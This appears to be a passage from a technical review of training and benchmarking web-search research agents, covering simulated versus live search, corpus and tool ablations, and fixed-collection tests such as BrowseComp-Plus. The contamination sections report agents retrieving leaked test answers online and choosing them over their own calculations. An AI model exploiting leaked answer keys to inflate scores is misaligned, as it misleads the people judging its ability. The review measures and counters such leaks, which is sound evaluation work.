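Some live tests also leave out much of what makes the web difficult. *SAGE* gives its agent the top three excerpts for each query. In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, the search tool supplies cleaned passages, so the agent never opens a page. An agent could do well on either test without learning to handle a page that won't load or a fact hidden among menus and advertisements.

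### Evidence of a gap

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a 2026 study by Wan and others found a sim-to-real gap in agents trained with local search. In citing the study, they don't give the size of the gap or describe the local collection, so the finding can't be compared in detail with their own result. They also write that agents trained on ready-made local collections, such as Wikipedia or a large set of web documents, often do worse than agents trained with live search.

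These findings are compatible with DR Tulu 2's. Chen and colleagues kept the training questions the same and found that their expanded corpus produced better agents than a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. A team that used only a fixed collection could therefore find a gap between simulation and the live web where Chen and colleagues found none. Whether this explains the result of Wan and others depends on what their agents searched.

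Some developers have used simulation mainly for early experiments. *WebSailor-V2* (2026) describes a simulator for quick, cheap experiments with training algorithms, followed by final training on the real web. *REDSearcher* (2026) describes a local environment with tens of millions of documents, built because live search was too unstable and expensive for early experiments. Both teams trusted simulation enough to choose between training methods. Their choices are a reason for caution about relying on it for the finished agent, but they don't show how much performance differs between simulation and the live web.

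### Why simulated search can be too clean

A simulation may be too easy even if all its pages are real. *VideoResearchAgent* argues that if relevant pages keep appearing near the top of the search results, an agent can learn to trust the results without checking them and get little practice at recovering from a failed search. On the live web, the right video may rank low, sit among distractors or not appear at all.

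The project's remedy is to make the simulated search engine less reliable. It borrows the idea from domain randomisation, in which researchers keep varying a simulation so that the real world falls within the range of conditions the agent has practised on. For each query $q_t$, the program first retrieves a pool of candidates and draws a retrieval condition at random:

$$C_t = \mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}(q_t, K_{\text{pool}}), \qquad z_t \sim p_{\text{RDR}}$$

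Here $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ is the local retriever, $K_{\text{pool}}$ is the size of the pool, and $p_{\text{RDR}}$ gives the probability of each condition. The program uses the condition $z_t$ to alter the results the agent sees. It could reorder the results, mix in distractors or withhold a relevant video to match the faults of live search.

Simulated search failures might help by teaching an agent to persist. If the simulator withholds the crucial video from a random 20% of searches, an agent that gives up after one search succeeds 80% of the time, while one that rephrases its query and tries once more succeeds 96% of the time. GRPO will tend to reinforce the extra search. In a clean simulator, both agents succeed every time, so the reward doesn't favor persistence.

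Adding too many faults to the simulation would make good plans fail often and the rewards noisy. The faults also need to resemble those of the live web. Random faults are easy to add, but they don't teach the agent what to do when a real search engine ranks a page low for every similar query. Rephrasing won't help then, and the agent has to approach the question from another direction.

DR Tulu 2 provides some indirect evidence that skills learned in simulation carry over to the live web. After training with a weaker retriever, its agents searched more persistently and did better on the live web.

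### Which conditions seem to matter

The best-supported condition for transfer is that the corpus contains the evidence for the training questions. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* examined 9,000 training questions and found that an old Wikipedia snapshot lacked the evidence for 3,321 of them, or 37%. Repairing the corpus affected results more than the choice of training algorithm did. When every training question was answerable, the two versions of the corpus gave nearly the same results, so the missing pages caused the difference. The study compared stored collections with each other, but the same fault would look like a sim-to-real gap if a stored collection were compared with live search.

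The corpus probably also needs the pages an agent would find when it follows a wrong idea, which would explain why DR-Anything's expanded corpus worked better than a fixed one. *REDSearcher* recommends a large collection with plenty of distracting material, and its local environment includes everything its question-writing process retrieved. It also gives its search tool the same format as real search services. On BrowseComp-Plus, QUEST kept calling tools that weren't available, which suggests that matching the format is a sensible precaution.

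The length of the task may also matter. ProMMSearchAgent needed only a few searches per question, and it lost little by training on Wikipedia even though Wikipedia lacked many of the answers. In a task that takes 100 searches, an agent trained on an incomplete collection would have many more chances to go wrong. Live training also becomes harder at that length, because one failed search can spoil the attempt. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

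### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would train several copies of one model on the same questions, after checking that every question can be answered both on the live web and from the local pages. It would compare four search environments:

- live search
- a ready-made collection with the evidence for each question added
- the same collection expanded with pages from likely queries, as in DR-Anything
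- the expanded collection with randomised faults in the search results

Training on the ready-made and expanded collections would show how much realistic distractors help, and training on the randomised version would show whether clean results are a problem. Comparing each with live search would measure the gap directly. Each environment would need at least three training runs to show how much the results vary by chance. Ai2 puts live search fees at $4,548 per run, so three live runs would cost about $13,600 in search fees, which a well-funded laboratory could afford.

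Researchers should allow the agents more than 100 searches per question and run all the live-web tests in the same week. Saving each agent at regular intervals would let researchers compare them after equal training time as well as after equal numbers of updates. The tests should include separately scored questions about recent events, and researchers should record what each agent does when a page fails to load. Live training ought to have its clearest advantage in these cases, and an average over general tests could hide it. If the agents trained on the live web did better only in these cases, a project could do most of its training in simulation and finish on the live web.

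## Which design choices make the difference?

Agents from different projects usually differ in many ways, so a gap between their scores is poor evidence about any single choice. Ablations, which change one part of a system and keep the rest the same, are more informative. OpenResearcher, LiteResearcher and DR Tulu 2 each report several. These ablations cover which pages to store, which runs to imitate, which tools to provide, how long to let the agent search, how good its retriever should be and how to organise RL.

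OpenResearcher's ablations use BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 questions, so each question changes the score by 0.12 points. LiteResearcher's ablations rely mainly on GAIA, where each question changes the score by almost a full point, so a lead of two or three points there could easily be due to chance.

### Storing the evidence

Removing the roughly 10,000 gold documents from the corpus had the largest effect in any of these experiments. Li and colleagues had the teacher attempt their roughly 6,000 questions again, four times each, with and without those documents, then compared students trained on the two sets of runs.

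| Measure | With gold documents | Without gold documents |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's gold-document hit rate | 29.54 | 1.73 |
| Teacher's accuracy on the training questions | 56.86 | 43.81 |
| Student's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus | 54.81 | 6.35 |

The teacher's score fell by 13 points and the student's by 48. The student also scored well below the 20.8 that Nemotron-3-Nano scores without this training.

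Unequal amounts of training data may explain a little of this, though Li and colleagues give no training-set size for either student. The score of 54.81 is also that of the main OpenResearcher model, which trained on about 55,000 correct runs from 16 attempts per question. Li and colleagues probably reused that model for the comparison, in which case the other student may have had only a fifth as much data. If both students instead trained on four attempts at each of the 6,000 questions, the amounts would be closer, with about 13,600 of the 24,000 runs correct with the gold documents and 10,500 without them.

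Even a fivefold difference in training data is unlikely to lower the score by 48 points. OpenSeeker performed well with 11,700 runs, and OffSeeker's student model scored only 4.5 points lower on BrowseComp-ZH when it trained on 2,000 examples instead of the full set.

A better explanation is that the student may have learned to guess. The teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, could still answer 44% of the questions without the gold documents. Some of the evidence may also be in the 15 million background pages, but the teacher must already know many of the answers. If the team then kept only the correct runs, as it did for the main model, many of the remaining examples would show a long, fruitless search followed by a correct answer from memory. A student a quarter of the teacher's size can copy that behaviour without knowing the answers. It would then guess wrongly on BrowseComp-Plus, where the questions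 are too obscure for most models to answer from memory.

The comparison with 20.8 may also mislead. Li and colleagues say they trained the "Base" version of Nemotron-3-Nano, a label that normally means a model has learned only to continue text. Such a model would be unlikely to answer half of GAIA's questions, so the untrained scores probably belong to NVIDIA's finished version, which can already use tools. If so, the bad runs failed to teach the skill behind the 20.8 score rather than destroying it.

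The student's test runs would help show whether it has learned to guess, answering quickly and wrongly, or to search fruitlessly until its turns run out.

In DR Tulu 2, Chen and colleagues used RL and got a better agent from an expanded corpus than from a fixed one. The expansion added both pages that supply missing evidence and pages an agent would find when following a wrong idea, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The result agrees with what *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* found about repairing an incomplete corpus. Three groups, using different models and both main training methods, have found that the contents of the corpus matter a great deal. The 48-point figure is much less certain than that general finding, because it comes from one comparison with unknown amounts of data.

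### Choosing which runs to imitate

Projects that train by imitation usually discard any run that ends in a wrong answer. Li and colleagues tested whether this helps by training the same student model the same way on different selections of runs.

| Runs used for training | Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|
| Correct only | 54.81 |
| Incorrect only | 55.06 |
| Both | 54.46 |

The best and worst scores are five questions apart, and Li and colleagues sensibly decline to interpret the order.

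Runs that end in a wrong answer can still be useful for training, because SFT trains the student to predict every thought and tool call in a run, and the final answer is only a few words at the end of perhaps 50 calls. For example, a teacher might break a question into parts, search for each one, open suitable pages and then confuse two people with the same name. A student that imitates this run still gets useful practice at nearly everything except the last step. The false answer does little harm, because the test questions are about other things, which the student can look up. Imitation therefore seems to teach the student how to do research, including when to search again and when to stop, much more than it teaches facts.

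The wrong runs may also have an advantage that offsets their mistakes. They come from harder questions and average 71.7 tool calls, compared with 38.4 for correct runs. A student model trained on them therefore gets more examples of persistent searching, which BrowseComp-Plus requires. The scores could be equal because this benefit offsets the harm from learning worse judgement. Researchers could test this by pairing correct and wrong runs of similar length on the same question.

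The amount of data is uncertain here too. Using every run would give about 55,000 correct examples, 42,000 incorrect ones and 97,000 in the mixture. If Li and colleagues used them all, the mixture nearly doubled the data without improving performance, which would suggest that the student had already learned what it could from this teacher.

Failed runs account for about 59% of the teacher's tool calls, so a team that keeps only correct runs discards most of the searching it paid for. A team that doesn't filter for correctness could use those runs, and could also train on runs for questions whose answers nobody knows, such as real users' questions.

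However, the experiment doesn't show that every run is suitable for training. Before it began, the team had removed runs that contained malformed tool calls, grew too long or reached no answer. LiteResearcher also drops runs that repeat a call more than three times or use fewer than two calls, and OpenSeeker-v2 drops short ones. These filters concern how the agent works, so they may matter even if the correctness of the final answer doesn't. A weaker teacher's failed runs might also be less useful for training than those of GPT-OSS-120B.

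A student trained on confident mistakes might be more confident when it is wrong, and this test would not detect that because it measures only accuracy. The OpenResearcher team could check, since its prompt asks for a confidence score with every answer. The result also doesn't apply to RL with a right-or-wrong reward, where correctness alone determines how an attempt is scored.

The filtering result casts doubt on the explanation for the 6.35% score. The teacher's wrong runs must often have missed the gold documents too, yet a student trained on them scored 55%. Perhaps most of the wrong answers came from pages the teacher misread, so that student still learned to take its answers from pages, while the student trained on correct runs from the depleted corpus learned to rely on memory. This difference alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between 55% and 6%. The low score may also be due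 to a fault in that one training run. Repeating the run would take little compute, since training the main student took only eight hours on eight GPUs.

### Providing the right tools

For the comparison of tools, Li and colleagues used the teacher itself on BrowseComp-Plus, with the same prompt and retriever each time.

| Tools | Accuracy | Gold-document hit rate | Average turn of first hit | Tool calls | Tokens |
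|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 43.86 | 1.45 | 41.0 | 70.6 | 80,512 |
| Search and open | 56.39 | 51.20 | 20.6 | 53.6 | 58,094 |
| Search, open and find | 62.17 | 53.37 | 17.2 | 50.0 | 52,249 |

Letting the agent open pages added 12.5 points. With search alone, it gets only short excerpts, and if an excerpt leaves out a date it needs, it can only search again for a different excerpt. That would explain why the search-only agent made 17 more calls and still scored lower.

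The find tool added another 5.8 points, or about 48 questions, and reduced the number of tokens by a tenth. With it, an agent looking for "MIT" in a long biography can go straight to the right line instead of reading the whole page, which leaves more room for the rest of its research.

The hit rates are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues don't define them. Other figures in the paper imply that a gold document appeared among the search results in about nine runs out of ten, so the hit rates can't be the share of runs in which that happened. It is safer to use them as a rough comparison between the rows than as a measure of how often the agent found its evidence.

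The experiment also changed the tools only during testing, and no student trained with fewer tools. An agent that has learned to open pages may do badly without that tool partly because the situation is unfamiliar. QUEST, for example, did badly when it kept calling tools that its test didn't provide. A student trained with search alone might learn to write queries that return better excerpts, but this probably wouldn't make up for never seeing a full page.

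The value of find probably depends on what the open tool returns. LiteResearcher has no find tool, but its browse tool serves much the same purpose by summarising each page based on the agent's query. The summary requires another model, whereas find is a simple text search.

### Allowing enough turns

Li and colleagues also raised the turn limit gradually, keeping the model, prompt and corpus the same. Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose steadily, then began to level off beyond about 100 turns.

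One reason is that more searching often won't help with the questions still unsolved at that point. Among the teacher's training runs, the median successful run used 24 tool calls and the median failed one used 79. An agent that has made 100 calls has usually misunderstood the question or settled on a bad line of search, and another 50 calls in the same direction are unlikely to help.

Memory could be another reason for the levelling off. In the tool experiment, the full set of tools used about 1,050 tokens per call, so 100 calls would take about 105,000 tokens, and the teacher's training runs were limited to 128,000. If the turn experiment had a similar token limit, many runs would have been close to it by turn 100, and allowing more turns could not have helped them much. This is plausible because QUEST's BrowseComp score rose by 19 points when the agent cleared its context each time the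 window filled up. The levelling off may therefore be due as much to one agent's limited memory as to how long web research needs to be.

A hundred turns is also only a guide to what works on average. In LiteResearcher's search for the author with the wolf nightmare, the decisive query came at turn 113. A higher limit mainly adds turns on questions that the agent will get wrong anyway, so a team that cares about hard questions may reasonably accept the extra turns.

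Ai2 also makes a sensible argument for allowing many turns during training. But it introduced DR-Tulu2-4B's 150-call limit along with new questions, new environments and a newer starting model, so the agent's final score doesn't isolate the effect of the extra calls.

### Making search harder on purpose

Chen and colleagues found that training an agent with a weaker retriever led to more persistent searching and higher accuracy on the live web than training with a stronger dense retriever, a result they call surprising.

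A possible explanation is that, under GRPO, the agent learns nothing from a question when all eight attempts succeed. Suppose the agent solves a certain question 98% of the time with a strong retriever and 70% of the time with a weak one. All eight attempts would then succeed 85% of the time with the strong retriever but only 6% of the time with the weak one. The agent can therefore learn from this easy question far more often with the weak retriever, and the rewarded attempts will tend to be those in which it rephrased its query and tried again.

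The weaker retriever might also simply resemble commercial search more closely. A dense retriever matches meanings, so it can return useful results for a vague query that a commercial service would handle badly. If the benefit comes from difficulty, a team could keep its strong retriever and write harder questions, but if it comes from resemblance, the team should copy the live service's behaviour.

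Work on improving the retriever seems to suggest the opposite. In *BRIDGE*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary RL penalises the agent for failures the retriever caused. If a search about brown tumours returns one passage on the relevant hormone disorder and another on unrelated finger lesions, a wrong answer earns no reward, and the retriever gets no signal about which passage was useful. They therefore train the retriever and the agent in turn, and report gains of up to 7.1 points for a 3B model and 9.6 for a 7B model across seven question-answering tests.

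The two findings are compatible. BRIDGE improves the retriever so that the agent can answer with better evidence, and an agent that keeps its retriever after training benefits from a good one. DR Tulu 2's agent instead switches from its training retriever to the live web. BRIDGE's questions are also shorter than those DR Tulu 2 trains for, so persistence matters less for them.

Past some point, weakening the retriever must do harm. If it never returns the evidence, the agent is in the same position as OpenResearcher's teacher without gold documents. The useful range lies somewhere between finding the page at once and never finding it, and testing several retrievers of different quality would show where.

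### Organising the reinforcement learning

LiteResearcher's ablations concern how to run RL once the environment exists. One compares its strictly on-policy training, which uses each batch of attempts for a single update, with an off-policy version that splits each batch into parts, for example 256 attempts into four, and makes several updates in a row.

The off-policy version earned higher rewards much sooner, but its rewards eventually declined, while the on-policy version kept improving. On GAIA, the on-policy version reached 68.9% and the off-policy version 66.8%. They differ by only about two questions, so the reward curves are better evidence.

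Qu and colleagues suspect that long attempts make the problem worse because small changes in the model compound. If an update makes each token just 0.1% more likely, a whole attempt of 10,000 tokens becomes about 22,000 times as likely. By the fourth update, the model may be learning from attempts that it would no longer make. The hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it would require running the same comparison on short and long tasks.

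In this example, on-policy training needs about four times as many searches per update, which is affordable with a local retriever. A team that pays for live search and can manage only a short run might do better to reuse its attempts and stop before the rewards decline.

The evidence for training in stages is weaker. GAIA accuracy levelled off at 64.7% in the first stage and rose to 68.3% after the second began. Qu and colleagues attribute the improvement to harder questions, but they changed three things at once. They filtered the questions again, added 1,800 science questions and a wider mix of other sources, and raised the length limit. The longer limit alone could have improved accuracy by letting the model finish attempts that had been running out of space. No copy of the model continued training on the old questions with the new limit, so the experiment supports the second stage as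 a whole but doesn't show which changes helped.

The training questions may matter more. A model trained only on multi-step questions, which a program builds from graphs of linked facts, scored 58.7% on GAIA and 66.3% on xbench-DeepSearch. A model also trained on LiteResearcher's plainer questions about single articles scored 66.8% and 71.0%. Qu and colleagues take this as evidence that variety matters more than elaborate design. But they don't say whether both models trained on the same number of questions, so the gain could come partly from more data. They also didn't train a model on the plainer questions alone.

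This ablation also suggests that poorly chosen questions can limit RL as much as an unreliable search service. AgentCPM-Explore, which trained on the live web, gained only 3.8 points on GAIA from RL, and Qu and colleagues blame the noise of the live environment. But the LiteResearcher copy trained with only multi-step questions gained just 3.1 points in a clean simulation, assuming it started from the 55.6% that LiteResearcher's model scored after SFT.

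DR Tulu 2 suggests that variety also helps on a larger scale. Chen and colleagues trained their model in one environment after another, and its average score kept rising as they added science and finance. The model also improved on tests outside those subjects. However, each new environment also meant more training, so a fair control would train the model for the same number of extra updates on general web questions.

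### Adding reward to imitation

The most consistent result in LiteResearcher is that RL after SFT raised all eight test scores, with gains ranging from 4.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam to 15.7 on GAIA. Scores rose from 71.2 to 83.1 on Frames, which requires combining facts from several sources, and from 30.2 to 41.8 on Seal-0, where search results tend to conflict. Eight gains of this size are unlikely to be due to chance, but another round of SFT might have produced some of the same improvement.

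During the second stage, the agent also opened more and more pages per attempt and put more queries into each search. The same changes appeared on GAIA, which was not part of the training, so the agent had not merely adapted to its training questions. The changes also fit the finding from OpenResearcher's tools that much of an agent's accuracy depends on reading pages.

SFT makes this RL easier to start. LiteResearcher's model answered 1.8% of BrowseComp questions correctly before any training and 9.5% after SFT. If every training question were as hard as the average BrowseComp question, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would rise from about 13% to 55%. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true figures would be lower, but SFT still gives GRPO many more questions to learn from.

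A stronger starting model can make it unnecessary to begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a teacher's outputs. DR-Tulu2-4B did well without this step, but without a second copy trained with SFT first, it is unclear whether SFT would have improved it.

The ratings in this table are for the claim that the choice itself caused the difference.

| Choice | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Store the evidence for the training questions | OpenResearcher's student scores 54.81 with gold documents and 6.35 without | Strong that it matters, weak on how much |
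| Add pages from likely queries | DR Tulu 2's expanded corpus beats a fixed one on the same questions | Moderate |
| Keep only correct runs for SFT | Correct, incorrect and mixed runs give 54.81, 55.06 and 54.46 | Moderate evidence that it is unnecessary |
| Let the agent open pages | Teacher's accuracy rises from 43.86 to 56.39 | Strong at test time, untested in training |
| Add a find tool | Teacher's accuracy rises from 56.39 to 62.17 | Moderate |
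| Allow about 100 turns | Gains level off beyond that | Moderate, and may depend on memory limits |
| Train with a weaker retriever | DR Tulu 2's agent searches more persistently and does better on the live web | Weak to moderate, from one project |
| Use each batch of attempts once | GAIA 68.9 against 66.8, with steadier rewards | Weak for accuracy, moderate for stability |
| Train in stages | GAIA rises from 64.7 to 68.3 | Weak, because several things changed |
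| Add plain questions to multi-step ones | GAIA rises from 58.7 to 66.8, xbench from 66.3 to 71.0 | Moderate, but amounts of data may differ |
| Train in several subject areas | DR Tulu 2's average keeps rising | Weak to moderate, because training also got longer |
| Use RL after SFT | LiteResearcher improves on all eight tests | Strong |

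## Should agents be tested on the live web or on a fixed collection?

A live test runs an agent under the conditions in which people will use it, and can include questions whose answers change, such as who holds a record today. Many commercial agents come with their own search engine, which outsiders can't replace with a local one, so a live test may be the only way to compare them with open agents. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a Scale AI study, recommends testing search agents on BrowseComp and Mind2Web 2 rather than general knowledge exams, because people mainly use such agents to find current information and write reports.

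A fixed collection gives every agent the same documents. If researchers also use the same retriever and tools, a difference in scores must come from the agents or from chance. Marking the relevant evidence in the collection also makes failures easier to explain. Another group can repeat the test a year later without paying for searches.

### How live scores drift

A hard question usually depends on several pages, so it may become unanswerable even if each page is fairly stable. If a question needs six pages and each has a 2% chance of disappearing before the next test, the chance of losing at least one is $1 - 0.98^6$, or about 11%.

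BrowseComp-Plus gives a rough idea of how often web pages become unavailable. A few months after BrowseComp appeared, Chen and colleagues tried to download the pages supporting 1,142 of its questions. They failed to download at least one page for 137 questions (12%). The share of questions with dead or blocked pages was lower, because a language model had invented some of the addresses.

Many sites also block automated readers. *ScholarGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which failed evaluations were often due to anti-scraping measures and timeouts rather than the model. A block may stop one page-reading service but not another, so two equally good agents can get different scores if they use different readers.

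Changes in search ranking have less visible effects. An agent chooses its second query after reading the results of its first, so a small change in those results can lead to a very different run. If one team tests its agent in March and another in September, they can't tell how much of the difference in their scores comes from the search engine.

Drift can also raise scores. Han and colleagues tested agents from the search company Perplexity with and without a filter that removed pages published after each test's release. The agents scored lower with the filter on Humanity's Last Exam and on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. This suggests that newer pages had made the tests easier, although the filter relies on dates that some pages lack. An agent tested today may therefore have an advantage over one given the same test a year ago.

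### When the answers are online

Some of those newer pages contain the test itself. Han and colleagues call it "search-time contamination" when an agent's search returns material derived from the test, such as a copy of the questions with their answers. They searched the logs of three Perplexity agents for test copies hosted on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents retrieved one for about 3% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam, 1% on SimpleQA and 2–4% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. In some runs, the agent mentioned the leaked answer in its written reasoning and chose it over its own calculation.

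These questions might simply be easier, so high accuracy on them doesn't prove that the leaks helped. To check, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Because these are only 3% of the questions, the overall score would fall by less than half a point. But that figure covers leaks from only one website, and the gaps between agents at the top of a leaderboard are often smaller than that.

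Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks on any site. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical tests, several of which use exam questions that students and teachers have copied across the web. For about 24% of MedMCQA questions, the agent opened a page containing both the question and its answer. The figure was 8% for medical questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and about 3% or less for the other four tests.

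Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. The highest estimate comes from a set of only 149 questions, so it amounts to about six questions. They also compared questions with leaks to questions without them, assuming that both groups were equally hard. This is weaker evidence than blocking the leaked source and running the same questions again.

The rate of leaks depends heavily on the agent and its search engine. On MedQA, another medical exam test, Tongyi DeepResearch found a leaked answer for about 3% of questions. In a sample of 100 questions from the same test, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60. Leaks can therefore change which of two agents ranks higher, as well as raise both their scores.

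BrowseComp has the same problem on a smaller scale. In 2026, Anthropic revised the scores in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after improving its method of detecting what it calls "unintended solutions". The new method flagged 11 questions in the multi-agent version of the test. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still answered eight correctly, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also flagged 11 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only five answers were still correct after the rerun, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

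These corrections are small, but Anthropic was already blocking some sources, so an unprotected agent could gain more. Projects that keep complete logs can at least look for leaks afterwards. With a fixed collection, researchers can search for copies of the test once, delete them, and know that no new ones will appear.

### Building BrowseComp-Plus

BrowseComp supplied only questions and answers. To turn it into a test with a fixed collection, Chen and colleagues had to find the supporting evidence for each question and surround it with plausible distractors. They worked in four steps:

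1. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each of the 1,266 questions together with its answer. The model searched the web and listed the clues in the question, a page supporting each one, and the relevant evidence. It produced nothing usable for 124 questions.
2. They downloaded the listed pages and dropped the 137 questions with a missing page, which left 1,005.
3. Fourteen university students checked the evidence, which took over 400 hours. For every clue, they marked the passage that supported it. They also judged whether a person could answer the whole question from the documents. If something was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. This left 830 questions.
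4. To find distractors, GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries. Google returned up to 100 results for each query, and the team added the pages it could download.

The last step makes the collection much harder to search than a random set of pages would be. In the BrowseComp question about Plastic Man, a query for superhero shows with fewer than 50 episodes would return pages about many characters who fit that clue but have no connection with ascetics. An agent has to check the other clues before it can rule those characters out.

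The finished collection has roughly 100,000 documents, which average over 5,000 words each. Each question has an average of about six evidence documents, about three of which contain the answer. The answer can be implicit. For example, if a question asks how many papers someone has published, a page with their list of publications counts as containing the answer even if the number isn't on the page.

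Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents for each question, so it didn't have to search. It answered 93.5% correctly, and annotators confirmed that the documents also supported the correct answers to the questions it missed. Nearly every question is therefore answerable, and most of the difficulty lies in finding the evidence. This is even clearer with the open model Qwen3-32B, which answered 83.3% correctly when given the evidence and 10.4% when it had to search for it.

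### Changing only the retriever

A fixed collection lets researchers measure how much the search engine contributes to an agent's score. Chen and colleagues tested each agent with BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the dense retriever that OpenResearcher also uses. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents.

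| Agent | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.7 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Search-R1-32B | 3.9 | 10.4 |

The better retriever raised every score, by between 6 and 21 points. GPT-5 also needed slightly fewer searches, 21.7 per question instead of 23.2.

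The retriever can change which agent scores higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4 by 3.5 points with BM25 but lost by 7.5 with the dense retriever. Chance could explain much of the first lead, but not much of the second. A live comparison in which each company uses its own search engine can't separate the agent's effect on the score from the retriever's.

Later results give stronger evidence that the retriever affects the score. Wizwand's *Web-based Question Answering on BrowseComp-plus*, a page that collects published scores, lists Tongyi DeepResearch at 44.5 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 66.6 with a retrieval method called FABLE. This 22-point gain put a 30B open agent ahead of GPT-5 with BM25. A BrowseComp-Plus score therefore means little without the name of the retriever, and Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* ranks agents and retrievers separately.

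For a fair comparison, agents also need the same tools. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. OpenResearcher's teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 62.2% with tools for opening and searching pages, almost 20 points more than in the table above. Teams that use the same fixed collection therefore still have to report the agent's tools and everything else between the agent and the documents.

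### Collections for reports and academic search

BrowseComp-Plus covers short answers from web pages. Three other projects apply the same idea to different kinds of research.

DeepResearchGym, which Coelho and colleagues released in 2025, is for agents that write reports. Its main contribution is a shared search service that every group can query, which replaces live search with a large fixed collection. Chen and colleagues built their collection around 830 particular questions, whereas a general collection can serve new questions without another round of downloading. However, a general collection may not contain the evidence for a given question.

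*DR3-Eval* (Xie, Xiong et al., 2026) instead builds a separate collection for each of 100 report tasks. The team started with files from volunteers, mostly students, including documents, images and videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated search terms from these files, and the team sorted the resulting pages into three groups. Supporting pages contain the necessary evidence. Distractors come from the same searches but are outdated, one-sided or inaccurate. Noise pages come from searches on related subjects that don't help with the task.

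Each task comes in five sizes, from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. Every size has the same supporting pages, and only the number of other pages grows. This allows an experiment that researchers can't run on the live web. If an agent writes a good report at the smallest size and a poor one at the largest, the extra pages are the likely cause.

Xie and colleagues wrote each question after choosing the evidence, and required an agent to combine the volunteer's files with the web pages. Of 280 candidate tasks, they rejected 105 for having several plausible interpretations or no unique solution, and 75 for being too easy. The remaining tasks are probably clearer than most requests from real users. The collections are also small. Even at the largest size, they average about 465 pages, and some current models can take in a million tokens at once, so they could in principle read everything without searching.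 DR3-Eval therefore tests an agent's ability to judge sources better than its ability to find them.

ScholarGym tests agents on searching for academic papers but not on writing a report. It has 2,536 queries and a collection of 570,000 papers, and experts have marked the correct papers for each query. Shen and colleagues give separate scores for planning queries, running searches and judging which results are relevant.

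The overall score combines precision $P$, the share of the selected papers that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of the correct papers that the agent selected:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

GPT-5.2 had a recall of 0.837 and a precision of 0.305, for an $F_1$ of 0.447. Gemini 3 Pro found more of the correct papers, with a recall of 0.950, but also selected more wrong ones, with a precision of 0.199 and an $F_1$ of 0.329. A user preparing a systematic review might still prefer Gemini 3 Pro, because missing a relevant paper is worse than reading an irrelevant one.

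The separate scores also help locate mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro's searches returned 95.8% of the correct papers, and it kept nearly all of them. With extended reasoning turned on, the small model Qwen3-8B found 58.0%, but its final recall was 45.8%, so it discarded about a fifth of the correct papers it had found, which better search wouldn't fix.

ScholarGym includes a hard set of 100 queries, on which the best $F_1$ falls to 0.087. Shen and colleagues chose queries on which all the models they tested did badly, so low scores were inevitable. The expert labels may also be incomplete. A query has only about two papers labelled correct on average, and an agent that finds a third relevant paper loses precision if the labels omit it.

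### Is a fixed collection too easy?

The most common objection to fixed collections is that they make research easier than on the web. In BrowseComp-Plus, the evidence is always present, the pages always load, and a program has already removed the menus and advertisements. The team also dropped 436 of the original questions, including those for which neither o3 nor the students could assemble the evidence, so the dropped questions were probably harder than average.

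Chen and colleagues tested part of this objection by adding millions of pages from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web text. The enlarged collection had 9.77 million documents, nearly 100 times as many as before, though they report the increase as roughly tenfold. With the dense retriever, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% and Search-R1's from 10.4% to 8.3%. With BM25, both scores improved slightly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the smaller collection is adequate because the larger one leads to the same overall findings.

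This only partly answers the question, because both agents were weak and made fewer than two searches per question. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about agents that search 20 or 50 times. The dense retriever also still won with Qwen3-32B on the large collection, but its advantage was only 1.7 points, compared with 6.9 on the small one.

Rankings from a fixed collection don't always hold on the live web. In Wizwand's *Agentic Search on BrowseComp*, a similar compilation of published scores, GPT-5 scores 54.9 on the live test, which is close to its BrowseComp-Plus score with BM25 and well below its score with the dense retriever. Tongyi DeepResearch scores about 44 on both tests. OpenResearcher beats Tongyi DeepResearch on the fixed test but loses to it on the live one.

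OpenResearcher's results also illustrate the objection that developers can tune an agent to a fixed test. The project trained its agent with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the strongest retriever in the original BrowseComp-Plus comparison. This was fair, but familiarity with the retriever may have helped the agent. A team could also tune its agent unintentionally by trying dozens of versions on the same 830 questions and publishing the best. Testing with an unfamiliar retriever would reveal the first problem, and testing on private questions would reveal the second. Wang and colleagues also recommend private or newly generated questions, though their reason is that agents are less likely to find the answers online.

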